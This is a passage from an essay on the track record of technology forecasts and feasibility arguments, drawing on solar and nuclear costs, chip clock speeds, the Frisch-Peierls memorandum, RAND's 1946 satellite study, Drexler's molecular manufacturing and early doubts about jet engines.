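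Farmer and Lafond applied their method to solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Their central forecast was that the price would keep falling by roughly 10% a year, to about $0.15 per watt by 2030. They gave about a 5% chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. Because they gave a probability, others can check their stated uncertainty as well as their forecast.

### Experts against models

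Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared the two methods directly in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. For six energy technologies with both expert estimates and observed costs, they used four versions of Moore's and Wright's laws to forecast 2019 costs, starting from various past years. They then checked these forecasts and the experts' against the actual costs. No forecast was made more than ten years in advance.

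The models did better than the experts. The models' ranges, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, contained the real cost much more often. Wider ranges are more likely to contain the real cost, and the experts' ranges were generally narrower. But CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from an Italian climate research centre that quotes the researchers, reports that the middle of the models' forecasts was also closer to the real cost for five of the six technologies. In it, the researchers warn against concluding that models do better in most cases.

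Both methods' central forecasts for 2019 were too high for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces. If so, the six results are not independent. A single wave of subsidies could have made several technologies cheaper at once, and in a decade without one, the other method might have forecast better.

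Other forecasters missed the fall in solar costs by even more. Way and colleagues (2022) report in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that the energy models researchers use to plan climate policy had solar costs falling by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020. They actually fell by about 15% a year. Ajay Gambhir, who studies energy costs, suggested one reason to Quartz in 2021: experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in ten years. That would explain why people were cautious, but not why the trend models' forecasts were also too high.

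Solar prices rose a little in early 2021, when the silicon used in the panels became expensive, but this did not end the pattern. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) finds that many projections for solar panels and batteries are still too pessimistic. Nuclear power, however, has become more expensive. In a recent post on Skeptical Science, the climate scientist Andrew Dessler puts its cost at nearly $200 per megawatt-hour, around four times that of wind or solar. According to Farmer and Lafond, experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. So it isn't enough to correct every expert forecast for pessimism.

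### The end of rising clock speeds

A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it runs through each second, and for decades it rose as transistors shrank. The chip industry published its expectations in the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, written by its own engineers. The 1999 edition projected speeds of 2.1 GHz in 2001 and 4.15 GHz in 2005, according to a 2001 report in Design & Reuse. The 2001 edition's projections started lower but rose faster. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) lists 1.7 GHz for 2001, 5.2 GHz for 2005 and 6.7 GHz for 2007, with long-term figures of 11.5 GHz for 2010 and 28.8 GHz for 2016.

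Intel was selling a 3.8 GHz processor by the end of 2004 and gave up on a 4 GHz version. In 2016, fast desktop processors ran at about 4 GHz, a seventh of the roadmap's figure. Intel's fastest desktop chip of 2024 reached 6.2 GHz, only in short bursts, which was below the roadmap's figure for 2007.

The cause was heat. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to its capacitance times the square of its voltage times its clock speed. For a long time, each new generation of chips multiplied a transistor's length, capacitance and voltage by about 0.7 and its clock speed by about 1.4. Power per transistor therefore fell by about half (0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 ≈ 0.5). Each transistor also took up about half the area, so a square centimetre of chip gave off no more heat than before.

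In the mid-2000s, engineers could no longer lower the voltage, because transistors designed for very low voltages leak current even when switched off. With the voltage fixed, the same calculation gives 0.7 × 1 × 1.4, or about 1. Each transistor would then use as much power as its predecessor in half the space, and the heat per square centimetre would double with every generation, so chipmakers stopped raising the clock speed.

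Transistors went on shrinking, and in 2001 they were ahead of schedule. Semiconductor Digest reported that the industry had reached 130-nanometre features a year early and that the new roadmap had moved the 100-nanometre generation forward from 2005 to 2003. After clock speeds levelled off, manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processor cores on each chip. Programs that could divide their work among the cores kept getting faster, while the rest gained much less. Transistor counts and clock speeds had risen together for decades, but in 2001 only extrapolating transistor counts would have given a good forecast.

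The roadmap was also expert judgment, so this failure does not count only against trend extrapolation. The engineers' figures imply that clock speeds would grow 32% a year from 2001 to 2005 and about 16% a year after 2010, so they expected growth to slow but not stop. They also presented the numbers as targets and pointed out where nobody yet knew how to meet them. The roadmap listed several reasons why clock speeds could not keep doubling with each generation, but did not include the limit on power until 2007.

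### What experts can notice

Other experts had foreseen problems. In 2000, while clock speeds were still rising quickly, Agarwal, Hrishikesh and colleagues warned in *Clock Rate versus IPC* that the performance of conventional processors could not keep growing as it had. They expected smaller gains in clock speed and pointed out that the wires on a chip do not improve as transistors do. They were right about the slowdown, although heat rather than wiring stopped clock speeds from rising. No curve fitted to the clock speeds of the 1990s would have predicted the slowdown, because it was not yet in the data.

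For offshore wind, experts probably did better than a fitted trend would have. Some studies found that costs rose between 2000 and 2014, so a curve fitted to that record would probably have pointed upwards. Experts surveyed in 2015 correctly expected costs to fall, but the fall of 28 to 49% in five years was far larger than they had predicted. For onshore wind, where costs had been falling for a long time, experts and the historical experience curve both greatly underestimated how much costs would fall over the next five years.

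These cases show that experts can recognise a change before it appears in the figures, but not how often they predict a change that never comes. The nuclear forecasts suggest that experts can keep making such mistaken predictions for decades. When there is a long record of costs, a sensible forecaster would start from the trend and depart from it only for a stated physical or economic reason, such as the voltage limit or a material shortage. Others can then check that reason separately from the forecast.

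### Before the first device

Extrapolating a trend requires past data, and a technology that nobody has built yet has no price, production total or speed. Even soon after the first sales, the choice of formula can matter more than the data. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) examines electrolysers, the machines that split water to make hydrogen. Forecasters have to decide whether experience with one type of electrolyser, or in one country, lowers costs for the others. Different reasonable answers lead to very different cost projections, even with the same assumed saving per doubling of total production.

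*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method by Sievert and colleagues for projecting costs when data are missing. They ask experts how complex a design is and how much it has to be adapted to each site, rather than what it will cost, and then use the experience curves of older technologies with similar ratings. When they tried this on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to collect heat, 83 to 100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with the real costs. All three technologies had already succeeded, so the test shows only that the method can estimate how quickly a working technology will become cheaper.

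Forecasters can extrapolate trends only for the inputs and components of a machine that nobody has built. A power station that collects sunlight in orbit and beams the energy to Earth has no cost history, but rockets do. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) fits an experience curve to the cost of space launches and projects a fall from about $3,800 per kilogram today to $300 in 2040, if the mass sent into orbit keeps growing by 13.3% a year. The curve has been steeper since about 2010, so a forecaster who had fitted it before then would have expected slower progress. An engineer could use the projection to estimate when launching such a station might become affordable, but not whether the station could deliver useful power to the ground.

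## When could physics show in advance that a machine was possible?

Before anyone has built a machine, only calculation can show whether it could work. In a feasibility argument, the designer works out what the machine has to achieve, such as a speed or a signal strength, and compares it with what one particular design would achieve. A careful designer assumes the least favourable plausible value for any measured constant that is uncertain, and chooses materials that engineers already know how to handle. If the design still meets the requirement, some machine of that kind is possible.

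The argument fails if a constant lies outside the assumed range, if the calculation omits an important physical process, or if the design includes a part that nobody knows how to make. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of letters in which Eric Drexler compared his studies of molecular manufacturing to "pre-Sputnik studies of spaceflight" and to the chain-reaction calculations that preceded the Manhattan Project, the American wartime atomic bomb programme. The comparison is worth taking seriously because the bomb and the satellite now exist, while Drexler's molecular factories do not.

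### The uranium bomb

In autumn 1939 Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist at the University of Birmingham, published a formula for critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. He left out the numbers because physicists knew them only roughly. A few months later his colleague Otto Frisch asked what would happen in a large sample of pure uranium-235, which makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium. Reed recounts in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (2025) that the two men put rough estimates into the formula and got a critical mass of about 600 grams. The modern figure is about 46 kg, or 77 times as much. They had overestimated the fission cross section, which measures how likely a neutron is to split a nucleus.

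Frisch and Peierls underestimated the critical mass, but their conclusion that a bomb was practical still held because it required only that an aircraft could carry that mass, and an aircraft can carry 46 kg. If the true figure had been 46 tonnes, the same reasoning would have been badly wrong. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) told the British government that the critical size was the only uncertainty, since it rested on "theoretical ideas which have not been positively confirmed". They added that a larger value would make the bomb harder to build, and that a small separated sample of the uranium would settle the question.

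Frisch and Peierls expected the bomb to explode with the force of 1,000 tons of dynamite, but the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 times that much energy. They also said that the blast would probably cover the centre of a big city, as it did in Hiroshima.

The error in the critical mass affected their claims about effort more. They thought that separating enough uranium might take only several months in the most favourable circumstances, and that a German separation plant could be small enough to escape notice. But a bomb needed far more material than they supposed, and one of the plants the Americans built at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was among the largest buildings in the world.

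Frisch and Peierls wrote that they did not feel competent to discuss strategy, but their strategic analysis was rather good. They argued that no shelter would protect a population, so the best reply to a German bomb would be the threat to use a similar one. Reed sees this as an anticipation of Cold War deterrence. They also warned that the wind would spread radioactive material and that the bomb could probably not be used without killing large numbers of civilians. They thought this might make it unsuitable for Britain, but Britain joined the American project and later built its own bombs. These predictions depended only on the bomb's approximate power and its radioactivity, so the error in the critical mass barely affected them.

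The memorandum led the government to set up a committee of physicists under the code name MAUD. The MAUD Committee (1941) reported that its members had begun with "more skepticism than belief" but now thought a bomb practicable and likely to be decisive in the war. They admitted that being unable to test the main principle on a small scale was a serious difficulty. They estimated that a bomb with about 25 lb (11 kg) of active material would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. They thought the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943 if no major and entirely unforeseen difficulty arose.

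The first test took place on 16 July 1945, four years after the report instead of the predicted two and a half. The forecast counts as a miss under the 30% rule that Mullins and others used. It was still a good estimate for an industry that did not yet exist, although it took American resources to come that close. Britain tested its own first bomb in 1952.

The committee's cost estimate was much worse. It expected a plant producing 1 kg of uranium-235 a day to cost £5 million, or about $20 million at the wartime exchange rate. The one American plant of the type it recommended cost about $500 million. The whole Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, but much of that went on things the British estimate did not cover, including reactors, a weapons laboratory and rival separation plants.

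The committee also misjudged how to make the bomb's fuel. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the American programme, the MAUD report dismissed plutonium and three other ways of separating uranium. The Americans pursued several methods at once. Plutonium fuelled the July test and the Nagasaki bomb, and two of the dismissed separation methods helped to supply the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. A government that had trusted the report's judgement of methods as much as its physics would probably have had its first bomb later.

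### The satellite

The physics of reaching orbit was available much earlier. In a passage reprinted in *My Critique Of Drexler*, Drexler names the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky as a model for exploratory engineering, because he showed on paper that rockets could leave the Earth. Tsiolkovsky published the rocket equation in 1903:

Δv = *v*ₑ × ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)

Here Δv is the total speed the rocket can gain, *v*ₑ the speed of its exhaust, *m*₀ its mass at ignition and *m*₁ its mass when the fuel is gone. The logarithm appears because the rocket gets lighter as it burns fuel, so each kilogram of exhaust adds more speed to the nearly empty rocket than to the full one. The fuel burned early is used mostly to accelerate the fuel burned later.

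A satellite in low orbit moves at about 7.6 km/s. The rocket has to supply about 9.4 km/s to get it there, because gravity and air resistance slow the rocket on the way up. With an exhaust speed of 2.8 km/s, the mass ratio *m*₀/*m*₁ has to be e^(9.4/2.8), or about 29. Fuel would then make up 96.5% of the rocket's mass at launch, leaving 3.5% for the tanks, engine, controls and cargo.

RAND's *Preliminary Design of an Experimental World-Circling Spaceship* (1946) showed why no single-stage rocket of the time could reach orbit. The engineers estimated that in a rocket burning alcohol and liquid oxygen, like the German V-2, the structure alone would take up about 16% of the weight. Even with no cargo, the mass ratio (fueled weight divided by empty weight) could not exceed 1/0.16, or 6.25, which gives a top speed of 5.1 km/s. Liquid hydrogen produces a faster exhaust, but it needs such bulky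 tanks that the engineers estimated the structure would take up 25% of the weight. A bigger rocket would not help either, because they found that tanks took up a growing share of the weight in very large rockets, although many people had assumed that the structure's share would shrink with size.

The solution is to drop the empty tanks on the way. If three stages each supply a third of the speed, each needs a mass ratio of only e^(3.13/2.8), or about 3.1. Each stage then burns 67% of its starting weight, which leaves 16% for its structure and 17% for everything above it. Three such stages put 0.17 × 0.17 × 0.17, or about 0.5%, of the launch weight into orbit. That is a small payload, but any payload above zero is enough to show that reaching orbit is feasible.

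RAND's main design had four stages and weighed 233,669 lb (106 tonnes) at launch, for a payload of 500 lb (227 kg). Each stage would burn about 60% of the rocket's remaining weight, for a mass ratio of 2.5. The four stages together would have a mass ratio of 2.5⁴, or about 39. With an exhaust speed of 2.8 km/s, that would add 10.3 km/s to the rocket's speed.

The report was cautious despite a tight deadline. According to RAND, General Curtis LeMay allowed three weeks for it, because the Navy had just proposed a space programme of its own. The engineers first chose an orbit 100 miles up, where a simple model of the atmosphere predicted very little drag. A better model showed that the upper air was much denser. Even then, they thought their estimate of how long a satellite would stay up might be wrong by a factor of 1,000, so they moved the orbit to between 300 and 400 miles, high enough for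 the satellite to stay up even on pessimistic assumptions. Unlike Clarke, they did not count on atomic energy, although they called it the "real white hope" of spaceflight.

RAND's engineers warned that the launch weight was the "least definitely ascertained single feature" of the whole study. A 10% fall in exhaust speed, from 2.8 to 2.52 km/s, raises the required overall mass ratio from 29 to 42, so small errors in predicting the engine's performance can make the rocket about half as heavy again. The engineers also found too late that a hydrogen rocket with three stages, instead of the two they had drawn, would weigh only about 84,000 lb. Their designs showed that a satellite launcher was possible, but not which launcher was best.

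They estimated the time at about five years and the cost at $150 million, a figure they called very rough. They calculated only the $50 million for the vehicle, which they based on normal practice in the aircraft industry. They then assumed another $50 million for the engines and controls, and another $50 million for instruments, launch facilities, transport and the analysis of test data.

Sputnik weighed 84 kg and went up in October 1957 on a rocket that burned kerosene rather than alcohol or hydrogen. A month later the Soviet Union launched a satellite of 508 kg, more than twice RAND's payload. The first American satellite, Explorer 1, weighed only 14 kg and went up in January 1958 on a four-stage rocket whose first stage descended from the V-2. Vanguard, the official American satellite programme, cost about $110 million, and its first satellite weighed 1.5 kg. Both countries also relied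 on missile research that cost far more, so RAND's estimate of $150 million was probably much too low.

The five-year estimate is harder to assess, because nobody ordered the satellite in 1946. When the American government approved one in 1955, engineers needed less than three years, but they could draw on a decade of missile work. *Origins of the USAF Space Program 1945-1956*, a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, judges that the booster would have been troublesome before 1952, though probably no more so than the first supersonic aircraft. It attributes the delay mainly to conservative national goals, but also to small budgets and rivalry between the armed services. In late 1954 Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, said he "wouldn't care" if the Soviets launched a satellite.

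In February 1947 James Lipp, the RAND engineer who ran its missile division, foresaw how Americans would react to a foreign satellite. He wrote in a follow-up paper that the first nation to achieve something significant in space would be acknowledged as the world leader in military and scientific technique. He asked readers to imagine the "consternation and admiration" in the United States if another country suddenly turned out to have a satellite already. Americans reacted much as he described when Sputnik was launched in October 1957. Lipp's prediction was a judgement about politics and prestige, and the rocket equation showed only that another country could launch a satellite.

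### Factories that build with molecules

In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler applied the method to a far more complicated machine. The book begins with molecular-scale physics, including heat, friction and radiation damage. It then describes bearings, gears, computers and whole factories, and ends with possible routes to building them. Drexler told Open Philanthropy (2015) that he had argued more conservatively there than in *Engines of Creation*, his popular book of 1986.

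The central proposal is mechanosynthesis, in which machines hold reactive molecules and press them together at chosen places. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift through a liquid and meet at random. According to Open Philanthropy, Drexler thought such machines could place molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, less than the width of an atom, with each device performing more than a million operations a second. He also thought a factory could assemble a one-kilogram object in under three hours, and could make another factory as heavy as itself in about the same time.

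Heat would shake the parts, but this on its own does not rule out accurate positioning. A part on a stiff arm behaves like a weight on a spring, and its typical displacement is √(*kT*/*s*), where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* the temperature and *s* the arm's stiffness. At room temperature, with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, this is 0.02 nanometres, a small fraction of an atom's width. But the formula gives only the part's position, and a chemist also needs to know what happens when two molecules touch.

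That was the real subject of Drexler's dispute with Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a book by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, reports that in 2001 Smalley called self-replicating mechanical nanobots "simply not possible in our world". He argued that a machine would have to hold every atom involved in a reaction to control it. He said its fingers would be too fat to fit into the space, because they would be made of atoms themselves, and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held.

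In the letters that Baum introduced, Drexler replied that nobody had proposed such fingers. His machines would hold whole molecules, whose atoms stay in place because they are bonded to their neighbours. He added that enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines of living cells, also work without fingers. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, and that a chemistry limited to water cannot make steel, silicon or most of the other materials of modern technology. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes.

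Smalley's argument about water was weak, because chemists use many other solvents and grow diamond from hot gas. In a June 2004 letter, reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), Drexler reported that no scientist he had heard of would endorse the argument. Smalley's better objection was that if a robot arm pushes two molecules together, they will react, but mostly in the wrong way. He wrote that the reactions that work reliably may form "a very, very short list".

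Drexler's proposal depends on how many reactions can be made reliable enough. Suppose a component takes a million steps to assemble. If one step in 10,000 goes wrong, the chance of a flawless component is 0.9999 to the power of a million, or effectively zero. For 99% of components to be flawless, the error rate has to be about one in 100 million. Drexler calculated that controlling the positions of molecules could make reactions as reliable as the switches in a computer, "for suitably chosen reactants", and he planned to include spare parts to cover failures. Smalley doubted that enough suitable reactants exist. They couldn't settle this by letter because it takes experiments or very accurate quantum calculations for each reaction.

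Richard Jones, a British physicist who has written a book on the subject, was a more careful critic. In the Soft Machines post *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, he grants that Drexler's *Nanosystems* contains no obvious errors and breaks no physical law. Living cells already prove that molecular machines are possible. But cells exploit the random jostling of molecules, while Drexler's machines have to resist it, and Jones thinks advocates seriously underestimate how much trouble jostling and sticky surfaces would cause at room temperature. He also complains that many vital parts remain "black boxes", and that nobody has a convincing route from present technology to the first factory. The physicist Philip Moriarty adds in a comment on the post that no one had yet demonstrated a single step of mechanosynthesis as *Nanosystems* describes it.

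The National Research Council committee that found Drexler's calculations insufficient in 2006 took a similar position. According to Open Philanthropy, the committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rates or efficiency of such factories, and recommended funding experiments to test the theory. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive. It had seen no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible, though it gave the subject only a couple of pages and may have been considering Drexler's older proposal.

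The committee's verdict seems right. Frisch and Peierls relied on a process that physicists had already observed, and had one important number to estimate. RAND's engineers already had a working rocket, the V-2, which they needed to improve and stack. Drexler needed many new reactions and mechanisms to work together, and nobody had demonstrated any of the main ones when he published. Even if the calculations for each part were sound, there would still be a good chance that something essential was missing.

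Nobody had built a molecular factory by late 2026. The route that Drexler favours begins with proteins and other molecules that assemble themselves in water, and part of that work has advanced a long way. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer. But Jones's main doubt was about the next stage, in which these soft machines would build hard ones, and success with proteins doesn't show that they could.

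Forecasts of when the technology would arrive have done badly. In the mid-2000s the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small advocacy group, thought a working fabricator was plausible within a decade. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (2003), Kurzweil expected the technology to be helping to overcome poverty and disease by the 2020s. In about 2015 Drexler and Chris Phoenix told Open Philanthropy that a decade might be enough, given substantial investment and agreement on a route, but neither condition was met. The economist Robin Hanson, who admires *Nanosystems*, guessed in *My Critique Of Drexler* that the world had come 10 to 30% of the way in 27 years and had one to three centuries to go. That is also a guess, but it is as compatible with Drexler's physics as a forecast of a decade.

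### The machines that nobody remembers

The bomb and the satellite are famous because they worked, so they are a poor sample for judging feasibility arguments. A historian who starts from successful inventions and looks back for the calculations that preceded them will find that nearly all were right. A fair test would start from a list of studies drawn up at the time, including those whose machines failed or never found a sponsor. The collections that Mullins and others scored don't provide this test because they consist mostly of forecasts with dates rather than feasibility studies.

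The nuclear-powered aircraft would be on that list. FAS mentions that work on nuclear engines for submarines and aircraft made little progress in the decade after the war. The submarine *Nautilus* sailed under nuclear power in 1955. In 1956, engineers ran a jet engine on heat from a reactor on the ground, and a converted bomber carried a working reactor on test flights, although the reactor did not drive it. President Kennedy cancelled the programme in 1961, after it had spent about $1 billion. Shielding for the crew was very heavy, which matters much less in a submarine, and ordinary bombers and missiles could already reach their targets. A nuclear aircraft of some kind could probably have flown. The idea is rarely counted as a successful prediction, because nobody built one, or as a failed prediction, because nobody showed that it was impossible.

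The nuclear rocket, RAND's "white hope", had a similar fate. American engineers repeatedly fired nuclear rocket engines on test stands in Nevada in the 1960s, and the engines worked, but the government ended the programme in 1973 without flying one. Fusion power belongs in the sample too, since physicists have long had good reasons to think it possible, but nobody has yet built a fusion power station.

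A convincing study can also lead people to build the machine it describes. Frisch and Peierls's memorandum started the British programme, and the MAUD report then changed the American one. *The Manhattan Project* says that Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, had just received a disappointing report on uranium from his own scientists. A few days later he read a draft from London with specific plans for a bomb, and he and his deputy James Conant immediately strengthened the programme. Without the two British documents, the bomb might not have been ready before the war ended.

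This affects the four kinds of claim differently. Money cannot make an impossible machine work, so the atomic bomb test of July 1945 was real evidence that Frisch and Peierls had the physics right. It is much weaker evidence that a machine will be built if a sound calculation shows it is possible, because this calculation helped win funding for the work that confirmed it. RAND's satellite study shows how uncertain that effect can be. By FAS's account, nearly everyone in the Air Force who looked into the space proposals became an enthusiast, but the country still waited a decade.

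Drexler has argued that false claims that molecular manufacturing was impossible held back American work on it. Open Philanthropy found little money going to it directly. The United States budgeted more than $1.5 billion for nanotechnology in 2015 but had no programme focused on Drexler's kind, and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, one of the few organisations devoted to it, had an income of $2,194 in 2013. Jones thinks progress is slow mainly because the science is hard. With so few people working on it, it is difficult to tell how much of the slow progress each explanation accounts for. Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would make the field significantly larger.

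Another obstacle is that the early stages may have no buyers. *Theoretical Applied Science*, an essay on Drexler's method, calls this gap the "product desert" and proposes that designers write rough business plans for getting through it. Rockets avoided the gap because military spending on missiles also helped to develop satellite launchers. RAND's engineers had pointed out in 1946 that an intercontinental missile and a satellite launcher are nearly the same machine. Designed proteins also have buyers, but most are drug companies, which have little reason to pay for machines that work outside water.

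## Why did calculations that ruled machines out go wrong?

One sound design is enough to show that a machine is possible, so a critic who calls it impossible has to rule out every design, including those nobody has thought of yet. Most calculations against new machines cover only one design under the conditions of the time. They can be correct and still mislead people who apply them to the whole technology, as happened with the jet engine.

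### Buckingham's jet

In the early 1920s the US Army's air service asked the Bureau of Standards whether a jet could replace the propeller. In *Jet Propulsion for Airplanes*, Edgar Buckingham examined what he called "one of the most obvious schemes". A piston engine would drive a piston compressor, which would force air into a chamber where fuel burned continuously, and the hot gas would rush out through a nozzle. Buckingham finished the report in March 1922, and the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the government's aviation research body, published it in 1923.

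Buckingham assumed that the compressor took in air at sea-level pressure and was 85% efficient. He also assumed that the engine driving it would burn half a pound of fuel per horsepower each hour, and that the chamber would use 15 lb of air for each pound of fuel, as petrol engines did. He calculated results for speeds up to 350 mph but judged the scheme at 250 mph, the highest speed then expected.

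He first worked out how much fuel it took to compress a pound of air, then the temperature in the chamber, and from that the speed of the jet. From this he calculated the thrust, and so the fuel needed for each pound of thrust on a stationary aircraft. Finally, he calculated how much power that thrust would deliver at various flying speeds, and compared the fuel used with that of a 70% efficient propeller.

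The propeller aircraft needed 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71 lb of fuel an hour, for each horsepower of thrust. At a compression of ten to one, which was close to the best, the jet needed 7.2 lb at 100 mph, 3.0 lb at 250 mph and 2.2 lb at 350 mph, or about ten, four and three times as much. The jet's machinery would also be heavier and more complicated. Buckingham thought his fuel figures were probably correct to within 20%, so errors in the data could not explain the fourfold difference at 250 mph.

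The jet wasted fuel because it was so fast, at about a mile per second. An engine pushes an aircraft forward by throwing air backward, and any speed the air still has once the aircraft has passed is wasted energy. For each kilogram of air, the useful work is (*v*ⱼ − *v*) × *v*, where *v*ⱼ is the jet's speed relative to the aircraft and *v* is the flying speed. The energy that the engine gives the air is ½(*v*ⱼ² − *v*²). Dividing the first by the second gives

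propulsive efficiency = 2/(1 + jet speed/flight speed)

For example, with a jet speed of 2,000 mph, the efficiency is 22% when the aircraft flies at 250 mph and 40% at 500 mph. With Buckingham's jet speed of about 3,600 mph, it would have been 13% and 24%. In both cases, doubling the aircraft's speed almost doubles the efficiency. Propellers, by contrast, lose efficiency when the tips of their blades approach the speed of sound.

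### The same sum at 500 mph

By the late 1930s the fastest propeller aircraft were approaching 500 mph. In February 1939, according to Ellis and Brown's *NACA Investigation of a Jet-Propulsion System Applicable to Flight*, engineers at NACA's Langley laboratory in Virginia began reworking Buckingham's calculation for the higher speeds. They found that compressing the air heavily gained little near 500 mph. More compression turned more of the heat into motion, but it also made the jet faster, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. An aircraft could therefore use a much smaller compressor than the heavy one that had counted against the jet in 1922.

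They still expected a jet to burn a lot of fuel, but they thought a propeller aircraft capable of 570 mph, if anyone could build one, would burn at least as much. They also argued that in combat, a short burst of great power mattered far more than fuel economy. In 1941–43 they tested a full-size system on the ground, in which a piston engine drove a fan and fuel burned behind the fan. They had considered driving the fan with a gas turbine, but decided against it because gas turbines were still experimental.

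British and German engineers had already chosen the turbine. In a gas turbine, the hot gas turns a bladed wheel that drives the compressor, so the engine needs no pistons. Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, applied for a patent on a jet engine of this kind in January 1930. His 1945 lecture, *The Whittle Jet Propulsion Gas Turbine*, listed three advantages of using a gas turbine in an aircraft. First, the cold air at high altitude let the engine produce more useful work from a given maximum temperature. Second, the aircraft's forward speed did part of the compression. Third, the turbine had to extract only enough energy to drive the compressor, so its losses affected only part of the gas's expansion. Buckingham had examined the first two, but in his scheme cold air changed fuel use by only a few per cent, and forward speed saved little at the speeds he considered.

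Whittle's first engine was also designed to use much more air. It would take in 26 lb of air and burn 0.36 lb of fuel a second, or about 72 lb of air for each pound of fuel, compared with Buckingham's 15. The extra air made the jet cooler and slower. The planned thrust of 1,240 lb implies a jet speed of about 1,030 mph, which gives a propulsive efficiency of 39% when flying at 250 mph and 65% at 500 mph. On a stationary aircraft, the engine would burn about 1.1 lb of fuel an hour for each pound of thrust, compared with about 1.9 lb in Buckingham's scheme. Buckingham had considered using extra air, but thought the added losses in producing the jet would outweigh the savings. That may well have been true of a compressor driven by a piston engine.

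His result for slow aircraft has held up well. *The Gas Turbine*, a September 1946 article in Commercial Motor, put the threshold for practicable jets at about 450 mph and 35,000 feet. Below that, it gave the advantage to propellers driven by gas turbines.

### How readers lost the conditions

Buckingham concluded that there was no prospect that jet propulsion "of the sort here considered" would ever be of practical value, even to the military. "Ever" was too strong, because his result depended on the speeds of 1922. But he stated those speeds in his summary and described one way the answer might change. If a device around the nozzle could use the jet to drag in enough outside air to quadruple the thrust, he wrote, engineers would have to consider the idea seriously.

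Other people repeated Buckingham's conclusion without its conditions. Negrel (1989), in *Missed Opportunities*, counts four NACA reports on jet propulsion or related subjects between 1923 and 1933, all against developing it. *Exploring Unknown Technology*, a chapter of a NASA history, describes how Langley's engineers adopted the conclusion as their own. In about 1928 a naval officer proposed a jet driven by a gas turbine. Henry Reid, the head of the laboratory, advised against more research because no jet seemed to offer an advantage, with the "possible exception" of very fast military aircraft. He had some reason for this advice, since airlines were then trying to fly reliably at 100 to 200 mph, but the exception should have interested an organisation that advised the armed forces.

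The chapter replaces the words "of the sort here considered" in Buckingham's verdict with an ellipsis. It also criticizes him for assuming that an aircraft's turbine would be as heavy as an industrial one, although his scheme had no turbine. In its history of a later engine laboratory, NASA reports that he expected a jet to use five times as much fuel as a propeller at 250 mph. His figure for that speed was four, and he gave five for the lower speeds that aircraft had already reached.

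A journalist could report the condition on a limit and ignore it in the same paragraph. Soon after the air speed record reached 440 mph in 1936, Time reported a lecture in which George Lewis, NACA's research director, said that 575 mph was the highest speed aircraft could reach "with present wing design". The magazine said that man now knew the point at which progress must stop. But in 1935, at a conference in Rome, the German engineer Adolf Busemann had already proposed a different wing, swept back to reduce the problems of very fast flight.

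### The turbine that was too heavy

The case against the gas turbine was separate from Buckingham's and rested on poor results from real machines. Sanford Moss of General Electric led American gas turbine research before the First World War. According to Invention & Technology's *The Jet Plane Is Born*, even his best engine needed four times as much fuel as a piston engine for the same power, and he gave up the work.

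Gas turbines were so inefficient because the compressor used up most of the turbine's power. Suppose a perfect turbine delivers two units of work for every unit a perfect compressor needs. If both machines are 80% efficient, the turbine delivers 1.6 units and the compressor needs 1.25, which leaves 0.35 for thrust. If both are 65% efficient, the turbine delivers 1.3 units and the compressor needs 1.54, so the engine cannot keep itself running. A modest improvement in the turbine and compressor can therefore make a useless engine work.

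Whittle recalled a "curious tendency" to assume that the low efficiencies usually quoted were inevitable. He designed for a compressor efficiency of 80% when the general view was that 65% would be lucky. In the first tests, in 1937, the engine ran under its own power, but the compressor performed far below his expectations. He was still right that better design could raise efficiency. By June 1939 a rebuilt engine had run well enough for 20 minutes to win government support, according to *Lighting the Flame*, a US Air Force history (Young, 2002).

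A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences objected to gas turbines for aircraft mainly because of their weight. According to *The Prospects of Gas Turbines in Naval Propulsion* (Simpson and Sawyer, 1950), the Navy requested the study in 1938 to find out whether gas turbines could drive ships. After almost two years, the committee recommended building one for tests. It was much less hopeful about aircraft in its report of June 1940. It estimated that a gas turbine would weigh at least 13 to 15 lb per horsepower, against 1.1 lb for an aircraft's piston engine, and thought that existing materials could not close the gap. Negrel's thesis apparently describes the same committee when it mentions a board that found gas turbines suitable for ships but far too bulky and heavy for aircraft, though it dates this to 1938.

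The estimate was reasonable for industrial machines. McCutcheon (2023) writes in *The Northrop Turbodyne (XT37)* that the giant turbines used in oil refining weighed about 13 lb per horsepower, and that they put Army planners off gas turbines for aircraft. But a refinery or a ship needs an engine that lasts for years. Simpson and Sawyer point out that a life of 500 hours was enough for an aircraft's gas turbine, although users in other fields had not accepted one so short. A designer who needs only 500 hours can make the parts much thinner and run them hotter.

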